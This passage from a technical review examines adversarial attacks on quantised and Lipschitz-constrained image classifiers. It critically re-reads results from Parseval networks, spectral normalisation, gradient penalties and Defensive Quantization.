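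ZOO failed for a different reason. It changes one pixel by a tiny amount in each direction and compares the outputs. With rounded activations, the output usually stays the same, which gives a gradient estimate of zero. When the output does change, it jumps, and the estimate is enormous. SPSA shifts all the pixels at once, and Bernhard and colleagues suggest that its estimates work better on such a jagged function. Rounding can therefore hide gradients from query-only attacks too, and testing the 2-bit network with ZOO alone would have made it look extremely robust.

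Perturbations transferred poorly between networks of different precision. BIM examples computed on the full-precision network reduced the 2-bit network's accuracy to 32%, whereas a direct attack reduced it to 6%. BIM examples computed on the 1-bit network left the full-precision network's accuracy at 88%, barely below its clean accuracy.

Bernhard and colleagues give two explanations. One is quantisation shift, in which rounding maps the clean and the perturbed value to the same level and so cancels the attack. The other is gradient misalignment. They measured the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of different networks (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) and found values close to 0. But they trained each network separately, and two separately trained full-precision networks might also have quite different gradients. Without measuring the similarity between such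 networks, we cannot tell how much of the misalignment is due to rounding.

### Networks on microcontrollers

Rounding a single trained network avoids this problem. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, did so with three small image classifiers for microcontrollers, the cheap low-power chips in sensors and appliances. They converted each network to 16-bit and 8-bit integers after training. Their 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, with a clean accuracy of 87.5%, gave very different results depending on the attack:

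| Attack on the 8-bit network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack, run directly | 82.3% |
| Square Attack, transferred from the full-precision network | 29.9% |
| AutoAttack, transferred from the full-precision network | 9.8% |

Square Attack is a random search that adds square patches of noise and keeps those that raise the classifier's error. Running it directly on the full-precision network reduced accuracy to 6.1%, but the attack failed at 8 bits. Costa and Pinto attribute that failure to gradient masking. They found that the share of zeros in estimated gradients rose from 70.2% at full precision to 88.2% at 8 bits.

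They also conclude that 8-bit networks keep inputs further from the decision boundary, because attacks that see only the final label needed larger changes to fool them. On CIFAR-10, one such attack needed an average Euclidean change of 1.38 for the 8-bit network and 0.19 for the full-precision one. The AutoAttack result contradicts this conclusion, because AutoAttack fooled the 8-bit network on most images with changes averaging only 0.17. The label-only attack had failed to find these closer adversarial examples.

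Their transfer results do support quantisation shift. As the PGD budget grew, the 8-bit network's accuracy fell in steps on two of the three datasets, while the 16-bit network's fell smoothly. Perturbations that barely cross the full-precision boundary also transferred badly. The 8-bit CIFAR-10 network had 78.4% accuracy under DeepFool, an attack that stops as soon as the label changes.

The evidence that rounding misaligns gradients is weaker. Costa and Pinto report a gradient cosine of 0.00 between the full-precision and rounded networks on two datasets and 0.99 on the third. The cosine is zero even for 16-bit copies, whose accuracy under transferred PGD matched the original's on CIFAR-10. Rounding to 16 bits should barely change the gradient's direction, so the zeros seem more likely to come from a fault in converting the networks back to full precision for the measurement. *AERIAL* (2026),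 a study of 8-bit networks that classify brain recordings, found a cosine of 0.998. Accuracy in that study was about 22.5% under direct attacks and about 22.7% under transferred ones, so 8-bit rounding does not always cause masking.

*Breaking TinyML* tests a more realistic attacker, who sees only the labels a device returns. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues sent 50,000 images to an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network and trained a full-precision imitation on the labels it returned. Adversarial examples made with PGD on the imitation, at 8/255, lowered the device's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The same procedure left a full-precision target at 40.2%, which suggests that both networks share the weakness. The researchers nevertheless call the attack specific to quantised hardware, because direct query attacks work better on full-precision networks.

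### What a robustness claim should survive

These cases suggest a minimum test for any claim that rounding makes a network more robust. The test starts with white-box PGD that uses the exact rounded network in the forward pass and a surrogate gradient in the backward pass. The usual surrogate is the identity, but networks with tanh units or very large class scores also need a smoother replacement or a rescaling.

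AutoAttack should come next. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, a boundary-seeking attack related to DeepFool, and Square Attack. One PGD version uses a ratio of score differences as its loss, which does not change when all the scores grow by the same factor. The gradient-based attacks still need the surrogate gradient. Without it, AutoAttack would depend on Square Attack alone, which failed against the 8-bit network above.

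The evaluation should include a further query-only attack in case the surrogate is poor, and SPSA has the better record on rounded activations. The evaluation should also transfer perturbations from a full-precision network with the same architecture and training, using an attack that moves inputs well past the decision boundary. Poor transfer is only weak evidence of robustness, since quantisation shift can cancel a perturbation that a direct attack would have adjusted.

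If the network contains any randomness, including [precision that changes at random](#), each gradient step should average over several draws.

An image should count as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. If one attack fools the network on half the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but 0% when both are counted.

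## Limiting how much each layer amplifies a change

Holding every layer's spectral norm near 1 is one way to keep a perturbation small until it reaches the quantiser. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large norms but did not test the idea. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues turned it into a training method in *Parseval Networks* (2017).

### The Parseval penalty

If all the singular values of a square matrix W equal 1, the matrix is orthogonal: it preserves the length of every vector, and WᵀW equals the identity matrix I. The Parseval penalty measures how far W is from this condition:

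R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and β sets the penalty's strength.

To find the gradient, write E = WᵀW − I and change W by a small matrix H. To first order, E changes by HᵀW + WᵀH. Because E is symmetric, the two terms contribute equally, and ‖E‖²_F changes by four times the sum of the products of matching entries of WE and H. Multiplying by β/2 gives

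∇R(W) = 2β · W(WᵀW − I)

(The paper prints this gradient without the factor 2, which only changes the meaning of β.) A descent step with learning rate η is then

W ← (1 + c)W − c · WWᵀW, with c = 2ηβ

The matrix WWᵀW has the same singular directions as W, and its singular values are the cubes of W's. Each singular value s therefore changes independently of the others:

s ← (1 + c)s − c · s³

With c = 1/2, this becomes s ← 1.5s − 0.5s³. Brau and colleagues point out that this is the first-order form of Björck's iteration, a 1971 algorithm for finding the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one. A singular value that starts at 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999 over four steps. When s is a small distance e from 1, the next step reduces that distance to about 1.5e².

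Very small singular values take longer to converge, because one step multiplies them by at most 1.5, and a value of 0 never moves. Values above √5 (about 2.24) diverge. For example, one step turns 3 into −9. Implementations therefore divide the matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm before the first step.

Parseval training takes much smaller steps. Cisse and colleagues applied the formula once after each ordinary weight update, with c = 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, which moves a singular value of 0.5 only to 0.5001. A singular value near 1 would move half the remaining distance to 1 in about 1,150 updates if nothing else changed the weights, but the classification loss also changes them at every update. If the loss raises a singular value by 0.00003 per update, the formula cancels that increase once the value reaches about 1.05.

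The weights therefore end up nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal. In a fully connected network, Cisse and colleagues found singular values tightly clustered around 1, while ordinary training produced a wide spread. A large enough gradient from the classification loss can keep the spectral norm above 1, so Luo and colleagues overstate the penalty's effect when they say it ensures a norm of at most 1.

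Many weight matrices are wide, with fewer rows than columns. If W has m rows and n columns, with m < n, then WᵀW is an n × n matrix of rank at most m, so it cannot equal the identity. At least n − m of its eigenvalues are 0, and each adds 1 to the squared norm:

‖WᵀW − I‖²_F = Σᵢ (sᵢ² − 1)² + (n − m)

‖WWᵀ − I‖²_F = Σᵢ (sᵢ² − 1)²

Both sums run over the m singular values. For a matrix with 64 rows and 576 columns, the first expression has a minimum of 512 and the second has a minimum of 0. They differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient and the same minimisers, which are the matrices with orthonormal rows. Such a matrix has a spectral norm of 1, but it maps some non-zero changes to zero, so it cannot preserve every distance.

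### What the penalty leaves uncontrolled

A k × k convolution applies the same weights to every k × k window of its input. The penalty acts on these weights reshaped into a matrix with one row per output channel. This matrix describes the layer's effect on a single window, which *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues, 2022) calls the window map. The paper calls the layer's effect on the whole image the signal map. The two maps have different singular values because the windows overlap. Each input value appears in up to k² windows, so extracting all the windows can multiply the squared length of a change by up to k², and its length by up to k. The layer can therefore amplify a change by up to k even when the matrix has orthonormal rows.

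A 3 × 3 blur kernel with one channel and all nine weights equal to 1/3 reaches this limit. Written as a row of nine numbers, it has length 1, so it satisfies the penalty perfectly. But on a uniform area of the image, it adds nine equal values and divides the sum by 3, which triples any uniform change in brightness. Ten such layers could amplify that change 59,049 times.

Cisse and colleagues divide each convolution's output by the worst-case factor. They derive this factor for one-dimensional convolutions, where it is √w for a window of width w. The division restores the bound but shrinks the outputs of other kernels too much. For example, a kernel with a single weight of 1 at its centre copies the image unchanged, so dividing its output by 3 reduces every change to a third.

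Computing the true singular values avoids this compromise. If the convolution wraps around at the image edges, a Fourier transform splits it into one small matrix per frequency, whose singular values together are those of the layer. For an n × n image and c channels, the number of operations grows as n²c²(c + log n), compared with n²c²k² for applying the layer once with k × k kernels. With 512 channels and 3 × 3 kernels, that is more than 50 times the arithmetic, ignoring constant factors.

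Senderovich and colleagues reduce this computation by splitting each layer into three convolutions. The first and last only mix channels and have orthogonal weights, so the layer's non-zero singular values are those of the small middle convolution. Halving the number of channels in the middle reduces the computation needed to find these values about eightfold, but the layer can then represent only kernels of limited rank.

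Giving a convolution a spectral norm of 1 does little to limit how much it amplifies a change when combined with batch normalisation. At test time, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale. If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a scale of 1, this step amplifies every change in that channel tenfold. It also cancels any rescaling of the weights before it. For example, dividing the weights by 3 divides the standard deviation by 3 as well, so the normalised output stays the same.

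Residual connections weaken the bound too. Even if a block's inner layers f have a Lipschitz constant of 1, adding the input x back can raise the block's constant to 2, so twelve blocks could amplify a change by a factor of up to 4,096. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)f(x), where α lies between 0 and 1, so the constant stays at most 1. The network learns α, and a projection after each update keeps it in that range.

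The penalty also leaves out the final layer, where Cisse and colleagues use ordinary weight decay. Multiplying that layer's weights and offsets by ten multiplies both the network's Lipschitz constant and the gaps between class scores by ten, so the same perturbations still fool the network. A small constant is therefore useful only if it is small relative to the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class.

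### Parseval networks under attack

Cisse and colleagues tested Wide ResNets with orthogonality alone and with both orthogonality and weighted averages. They measured attack strength by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the Euclidean lengths of the image and the perturbation. At 33 decibels, the strongest attack they used on these networks, the image is about 45 times as long as the perturbation. For a typical pixel value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, this is a change of about 3/255 per value. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under FGSM at that strength.

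| Training | Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 95.6% | 67.2% | 79.7% | 34.5% |
| Ordinary | Orthogonality only | 95.8% | 61.4% | 81.1% | 33.0% |
| Ordinary | Orthogonality and averages | 96.3% | 69.1% | 80.7% | 41.2% |
| On FGSM examples | Standard | 95.5% | 84.9% | 79.2% | 51.8% |
| On FGSM examples | Orthogonality only | 95.6% | 85.2% | 80.3% | 52.6% |
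| On FGSM examples | Orthogonality and averages | 96.1% | 84.5% | 80.2% | 39.6% |

With ordinary training, orthogonality alone made both networks less accurate under this attack, and accuracy improved only when weighted averages also replaced the residual sums. The results were better under weaker attacks. At 40 decibels, where the perturbation is less than half as large, orthogonality alone raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 76.6% to 78.8%, and using weighted averages as well raised it to 81.8%.

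Training on FGSM examples helped far more than the penalty did, adding nearly 18 points on CIFAR-10. Cisse and colleagues conclude that combining the two is effective against strong perturbations, but on CIFAR-100 the full Parseval network trained this way scored 12 points below the standard one.

FGSM is also the only attack in these experiments, so these figures don't show that the networks are robust to a stronger attack such as PGD. The evidence on clean images is firmer, since accuracy rose slightly in every Parseval network on both datasets. A loose constraint of this kind therefore did not reduce clean accuracy.

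### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation divides the weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value each time the network uses it:

W ← W / σ₁

Miyato and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 to stabilise generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. In an earlier variant, Yoshida and Miyato added (λ/2) · Σ σ₁², summed over the layers, to the loss instead of rescaling the weights.

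Dividing by σ₁ sets the largest singular value to 1 but leaves the ratios between the singular values unchanged. Singular values of 4, 2 and 1 become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, whereas Björck's iteration, after an initial rescaling, would eventually bring all three to 1. If a signal lies in a direction that each layer halves, ten layers reduce it to about a thousandth of its size. This weakens perturbations in that direction and, equally, any information the classifier needs from it.

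The bound also depends on the estimate of σ₁, the largest singular value. Power iteration approaches σ₁ from below, so stopping early leaves the normalised matrix with a norm above 1. If the estimate is 1.9 and the true value is 2, the normalised norm is about 1.05, and twenty such layers can amplify a change by a factor of 2.8. Where a guarantee matters, Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which repeatedly squares the matrix WᵀW. The Frobenius norm of the result is never smaller than its spectral norm, so taking the appropriate root gives an estimate of σ₁ that is never too low.

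Spectral normalisation, like the Parseval penalty, needs care with convolutions. Senderovich and colleagues note that early versions normalised the reshaped kernel instead of the convolution itself, so the layer could still amplify a change by up to a factor of k.

### Penalties on the gradient

Instead of controlling each layer, training can penalise how quickly the whole network changes around each training image. For a small budget ε, the FGSM step raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its input gradient:

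L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓ L(x)‖₁

*Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) uses this approximation to show that training on one-step adversarial examples amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the gradient. A Euclidean budget gives the same formula with the gradient's Euclidean norm.

The penalty requires differentiating a gradient, a technique that Drucker and Le Cun introduced in 1992 as double backpropagation. Finlay and colleagues avoid the extra backward pass. They estimate the gradient's size by moving the image a tiny distance in the attack direction and measuring how much the loss changes.

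A gradient penalty gives no bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because it acts only at the training images. A function can be flat at every training image and steep between them. Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest gradient on the training data can grossly underestimate the true constant. Such a function would also mask its gradients, so gradient penalties need testing with strong attacks.

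In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) ran such a test on a Swin transformer, an attention-based image classifier. They started from a pretrained network, trained it on the thousand classes of ImageNet, and then attacked it with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Time per batch |
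|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.75 s |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | 1.85 s |
| Adversarial training, 3 PGD steps | 77.2% | 56.1% | 2.94 s |

The penalty gave more than 90% of the robustness of adversarial training with 63% of the compute, without training on perturbed images. Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the allowed perturbation grew, as expected if the gradients are not masked. Both methods reduced clean accuracy by more than six percentage points.

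The result depends on a smooth activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues repeated the experiment on a ResNet-50, once with ReLU and once with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. The penalty gave 60.3% clean accuracy and 30.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with GELU, but only 16.9% and 6.8% with ReLU. Adversarial training worked with both functions and gave 31.6% under attack with ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce a penalty on that gradient.

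This difficulty is probably worse in quantised networks. Their exact input gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty is already satisfied even if the network is not robust. With a straight-through estimator, the penalty would act on a substitute gradient, and reducing that gradient need not reduce the jumps in the real network's output. This is an inference, since the experiment did not include quantised networks.

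Other penalties use the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) describes how to estimate some of the Jacobian's norms without building the matrix, including the two-to-infinity norm, which is the largest Euclidean length of any row. Penalising this norm in a Wide ResNet improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

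*DREG* (2026) proposes a penalty for each layer. It multiplies the norm of each row of the weight matrix by the derivative of the activation function at the corresponding neuron's current input, so inactive neurons in a ReLU network add nothing to the penalty. But small row norms do not guarantee a small spectral norm, which is why Cisse and colleagues also require the rows to be orthogonal. For example, 64 identical rows of norm 1 form a matrix with a spectral norm of 8.

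### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

A layer can also compute its weights from unconstrained parameters θ by a formula that always gives a spectral norm of at most 1. The optimiser changes θ freely, and the bound holds at every step of training. If every layer and every connection satisfies such a bound, so does the whole network, and the margin then gives a certified radius within which no perturbation can change the answer. (A related approach changes the optimiser so that each update leaves the weights exactly orthogonal.)

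Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, introduced one of the simplest formulas, known as AOL. It divides each column of θ by the square root of a number:

W = θ D^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |(θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ|

If θ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), its singular values are 1.618 and 0.618. Then θᵀθ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), with row sums 2 and 3. Dividing the first column of θ by √2 and the second by √3 gives W, which has rows (0.707, 0.577) and (0, 0.577) and singular values 1 and 0.408.

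The bound follows from the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b². For any vector x, the squared length of θx is the sum of (θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ over all i and j. Replacing each product xᵢxⱼ with (xᵢ² + xⱼ²)/2 and each entry of θᵀθ with its absolute value never decreases the sum, and the result is Σᵢ Dᵢᵢxᵢ². Substituting x = D^(−1/2)y shows that Wy is never longer than y. If the columns of θ are orthogonal, W has orthonormal columns. Otherwise, some singular values of W fall below 1, as in the example.

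The Cayley transform gives exact orthogonality. It starts from A = θ − θᵀ, which changes sign when transposed, and computes

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

If A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), W is a rotation by 90 degrees. The transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, such as a reflection or a half turn in the plane. It also requires a matrix inverse. For convolutions, it works on Fourier-transformed images, so each layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse even after training.

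SLL layers, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), include the activation function and the residual connection in the formula:

f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹ · ReLU(θᵀx + b)

Here D is the same diagonal matrix as in AOL. The derivative of this layer is I minus a symmetric matrix, and the AOL bound keeps the eigenvalues of that matrix between 0 and 2. The derivative's eigenvalues therefore lie between −1 and 1, so the layer cannot enlarge any change.

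### The cost in expressiveness

Holding every layer to a norm of 1 rules out some 1-Lipschitz functions, such as the absolute value. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two layers that each have a spectral norm of √2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope. Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that no ReLU network with this constraint can represent |x| at its full slope.

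One alternative to ReLU is an activation that sorts its inputs. The simplest version, MaxMin, takes two numbers and returns the larger followed by the smaller. A first layer of norm 1 turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin turns that into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a second layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) returns |x| exactly. Sorting only reorders numbers, so unlike ReLU it never sets part of the signal to zero.

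An SLL layer uses ReLU to solve the same problem. With θ = 1 and b = 0, its formula becomes x − 2 · ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded, closed set. It is still not known whether this extends to functions with several outputs, such as class scores.

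A 1-Lipschitz network can still be hard to train to fit a function that it is able to approximate. According to *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), these networks generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it. In Parseval networks, by contrast, a loose constraint slightly raised clean accuracy. A strict bound on every layer limits how fast the scores can change between two similar images from different classes.

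Transformers are harder to constrain because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Some researchers rescale attention's dot products or replace them with distances, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A gradient penalty doesn't need a global bound, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues could apply one to a transformer.

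Strict constraints have become much easier to use in convolutional networks. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that includes AOL, SLL and several kinds of orthogonal layer. Training on ImageNet with its default orthogonal convolution takes at most 13% longer than with an ordinary one. The library replaces batch normalisation with a step that only subtracts the mean, and offers residual blocks that use weighted averages or transform only half of the channels.

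Boissin and colleagues also compute singular values directly to test whether each layer satisfies its bound in practice. These tests uncovered an error in the published code for the Householder activation, another function designed to preserve gradients. A missing factor of 1/√2 gave it a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1. Ten such activations would raise the bound on the whole network from 1 to 32, and any certificate that assumed a constant of 1 would be invalid.

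## Defensive Quantization: the penalty and rounding trained together

Defensive Quantization (Lin et al., ICLR 2019) was the first method to train a network with activation rounding and an orthogonality penalty together. It aimed to turn quantisation into a defence.

### One training step

Each block of the network applies a convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU6 and rounding, in that order. Suppose the convolution produces 5.4 in a channel whose average over the current batch is 1.2 and whose standard deviation is 2. If the learned scale and shift are still 1 and 0, batch normalisation turns 5.4 into 2.1. ReLU6 does not change 2.1, which lies between 0 and 6. Rounding to 4 bits gives 2.0, and rounding to 1 bit gives 0. The next block receives only the rounded value.

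The cross-entropy loss, L_CE, is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the correct class. Training minimises this loss plus the penalty:

L = L_CE + (β/2) · Σₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖²

The sum runs over the network's weight matrices, with each convolution reshaped into a matrix as in Parseval networks. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary quantisation-aware training.

The straight-through estimator passes the cross-entropy gradient back through every rounding step. In the example, the gradient passes through the activation of 2.1 unchanged, although the 1-bit network rounded that activation to 0. If ReLU6 had clipped the activation, the gradient would be zero. The penalty depends only on the weights, so its gradient does not involve rounding and is exact.

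Lin and colleagues also replaced the sums in the residual connections with the learned weighted averages from Parseval networks. The penalty is used only during training, so it adds no computation at inference.

The penalty adds little computation during training too. For a layer with c output channels, p positions in its output image and a batch of B images, computing WWᵀ takes c/(pB) times as many multiplications as the layer's forward pass. The widest layers of the CIFAR-10 network have 640 channels and 64 positions, so with 128 images per batch the penalty adds about 8% to the multiplications in their forward pass. The formula is written with WᵀW, which would take nine times as many multiplications as WWᵀ and give the same gradient.

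Lin and colleagues aim for a non-expansive network, in which no layer has a Lipschitz constant above 1. The penalty does not guarantee this, because it controls neither the overlap of convolution windows nor batch normalisation. Lin and colleagues measured how perturbations grow from layer to layer only in networks trained without the penalty. Their explanation requires the penalty to reduce that growth, but this remains untested.

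### Separating the penalty from the rounding

In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at each combination of precision and penalty strength, then attacked it with FGSM at 8/255. The table gives accuracy under attack. Its first row covers the undefended networks from earlier.

| β | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
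|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.3% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 14.1% | 19.0% | 30.2% |
| 0.0003 | 41.8% | 43.2% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| 0.0006 | 45.7% | 48.3% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 43.9% | 44.6% |
| 0.001 | 49.1% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 51.8% |

The full-precision column separates the effect of the penalty from that of rounding. With β = 0.001 and no rounding, accuracy under attack rose from 39.3% to 49.1%. Adding rounding raised it by another 2.7 points, to 51.8% in the best quantised network.

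Even those 3 points are a generous estimate, because they come from comparing the best of five quantised networks with a single full-precision one. Averaging over the five bit-widths removes this advantage:

| β | Gain at full precision | Further change from rounding, best bit-width | Further change from rounding, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −9.1 | −23.1 |
| 0.0003 | +2.5 | +1.4 | −1.1 |
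| 0.0006 | +6.4 | +2.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.001 | +9.8 | +2.7 | +1.8 |

Lin and colleagues write that the quantised networks consistently did better than the full-precision ones, but this is true only at β = 0.001. At the two weaker settings, seven of the ten quantised networks did worse.

The average gain of 1.8 points is also hard to distinguish from chance. At β = 0.001, the five quantised networks range from 49.8% to 51.8% with no consistent trend across precisions, so two training runs might easily differ by a point or two for reasons unrelated to rounding. The paper reports one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs.

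Still, the trend is what the hypothesis predicts. Rounding does great harm without the penalty, and the harm shrinks as β grows until rounding appears to help slightly. Without the penalty, more bits generally meant more robustness, but at β = 0.0003 the 1-bit network was the most robust and the 5-bit network the least. Lin and colleagues explain that coarser rounding can remove larger perturbations, provided something else keeps them within one step. If so, coarse rounding should have the clearest advantage under the strongest penalty, but at β = 0.001 the ordering disappears.

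The 10 points at full precision may not all come from the penalty either. The method also replaces residual sums with weighted averages, and in the Parseval experiments orthogonality alone lowered accuracy under the strongest attack, while adding the averages raised it. The increase from 41.8% to 49.1% is more reliable evidence of the penalty's effect, because those two networks differ only in β. At least 7 points therefore seem to come from a stronger penalty.

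Lin and colleagues varied the penalty strength β in a 4-bit network to find the best value. Accuracy under FGSM peaked at about β = 0.002 and then fell slowly, which they attribute to the stronger penalty interfering with training. They used β = 0.002 with 1-bit activations in their remaining robustness experiments, saying that this combination was the most robust. In the table above, however, the 5-bit network was slightly ahead of the 1-bit network at β = 0.001.

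### Clean accuracy at low precision

The penalty had its largest effect on clean images. The 1-bit network classified only 42.0% of the test images correctly without the penalty, but 95.2% at the penalty's weakest setting and 95.8% at β = 0.001, almost the same as the penalised full-precision network's 95.9%. Every penalised network in the experiment had a clean accuracy between 95.1% and 95.9%, compared with 94.8% for the full-precision network trained without the penalty.

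Lin and colleagues think the penalty helps by keeping activations inside the range the quantiser can represent. They tested this by training 4-bit ResNets with ReLU6, which clips activations at 6, and with ReLU1, which clips them at 1. The choice should not matter in principle, since the network can shrink its activations sixfold before clipping and enlarge them afterwards. Without the penalty, accuracy was 93.5% with ReLU1 and 94.4% with ReLU6, but with the penalty it was about 95.1% for both.

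This explanation suits the 4-bit networks better than the 1-bit one. A 1-bit quantiser on the range from 0 to 6 rounds everything below 3 to zero. Batch normalisation gives each channel a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before applying its learned scale and shift. If the values are normally distributed, only about one in 740 exceeds 3. A 1-bit network therefore starts with almost all its activations at zero, and shrinking their range would make this worse. The network can avoid this by learning a larger scale or shift, but it is unclear why the penalty would help it do so. The jump from 42% to 95% needs a better explanation, and preferably an independent replication.

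### Results under PGD and with adversarial training

FGSM is a weak test, so Lin and colleagues also attacked their networks with PGD and with perturbations computed on a separately trained VGG-16. They combined Defensive Quantization with three other defences. The first, feature squeezing, reduces the image to 5 bits per colour channel and smooths it with a small median filter. The other two are adversarial training with PGD and with R+FGSM, which takes a random step of half the budget and then an FGSM step for the other half.

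For both kinds of adversarial training, they drew the budget at random up to 16/255. About two thirds of the draws fall below 8/255, which probably helps clean accuracy. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. "DQ" stands for Defensive Quantization with 1-bit activations and β = 0.002. Rows without "DQ" are full-precision networks.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transferred FGSM | Transferred PGD |
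|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 39% | 1% | 63% | 64% |
| Ordinary + DQ | 95.9% | 53% | 4% | 59% | 50% |
| Feature squeezing | 94.1% | 35% | 2% | 62% | 70% |
| Feature squeezing + DQ | 94.9% | 48% | 6% | 62% | 70% |
| R+FGSM | 91.6% | 52% | 43% | 89% | 91% |
| R+FGSM + DQ | 94.0% | 63% | 50% | 91% | 92% |
| PGD | 86.6% | 46% | 44% | 83% | 83% |
| PGD + DQ | 87.5% | 53% | 50% | 86% | 86% |

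Without adversarial training, the method raised accuracy by 14 points under FGSM but by only 3 points under PGD, to 4%. On SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers, it raised PGD accuracy from 5% to 10%. At 16/255, PGD accuracy was 0% on both datasets with or without the method. An orthogonality penalty and rounding therefore do not make an ordinarily trained network robust at 8/255, and most of the FGSM gain disappears when the attacker takes more than one step.

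The method looks much more useful when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD from 43% to 50% after R+FGSM training, and from 44% to 50% after PGD training. On SVHN, it raised accuracy after R+FGSM training from 30% to 47%, the largest improvement under PGD at this budget. It also raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which adversarial training alone had lowered by 3 to 8 points, and left clean accuracy on SVHN at 96.6%.

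The advantage depended on the perturbation budget. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Defensive Quantization raised accuracy under PGD attack from 11% to 22% with R+FGSM training, but only from 20% to 22% with PGD training.

None of these comparisons includes a full-precision network with the penalty, so they cannot show how much the rounding contributed. Two other results suggest that it contributed little. Under FGSM, most of the gain came without rounding, and in the experiment that replicated tanh quantisation, rounding a PGD-trained network to 2 bits without a penalty lowered its robust accuracy by 1.6 points. The improvement of 6 or 7 points on CIFAR-10 is therefore most likely due to the penalty and the weighted averages. Testing an adversarially trained full-precision network with both would show whether this explanation is correct.

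Pavlitska and colleagues' review counts the paper as evidence that quantisation combined with adversarial training has a positive effect, but overlooks that this effect appeared only when the penalty was also present.

Adding orthogonality to adversarial training does not always help. Cisse and colleagues found the combination to be the most robust option for fully connected networks on MNIST, but on CIFAR-100 it did worse than adversarial training alone.

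### Transferred attacks

Lin and colleagues write that their method consistently improves robustness to transferred attacks and that they see no sign of gradient masking. Their CIFAR-10 results for ordinary training contradict the claim of consistent improvement. The table gives accuracy under perturbations transferred from VGG-16.

| Attack and budget | Ordinary | Ordinary + DQ |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 88% | 84% |
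| FGSM, 8/255 | 63% | 59% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 36% | 40% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 90% | 87% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 64% | 50% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 42% | 27% |

Five of the six results got worse, two of them by 14 points or more. On SVHN, the corresponding results stayed the same or improved by a point or two.

White-box PGD still did far more damage than transferred PGD, so these figures do not show the classic sign of masking, but they do cast doubt on the FGSM gain. If the method had removed many of the adversarial examples near each image, accuracy under transferred FGSM should have risen along with white-box accuracy. Instead, white-box accuracy at 8/255 rose from 39% to 53% while transfer accuracy fell from 63% to 59%. Part of the white-box gain may only reflect that a single gradient step had become worse at finding adversarial examples. The penalised network may also have happened to resemble the VGG-16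 more closely, so that perturbations transferred better.

In a separate experiment across bit-widths, the penalty made quantised networks more robust to transferred FGSM, as it did to white-box FGSM. Lin and colleagues don't discuss the conflict with the 1-bit results above.

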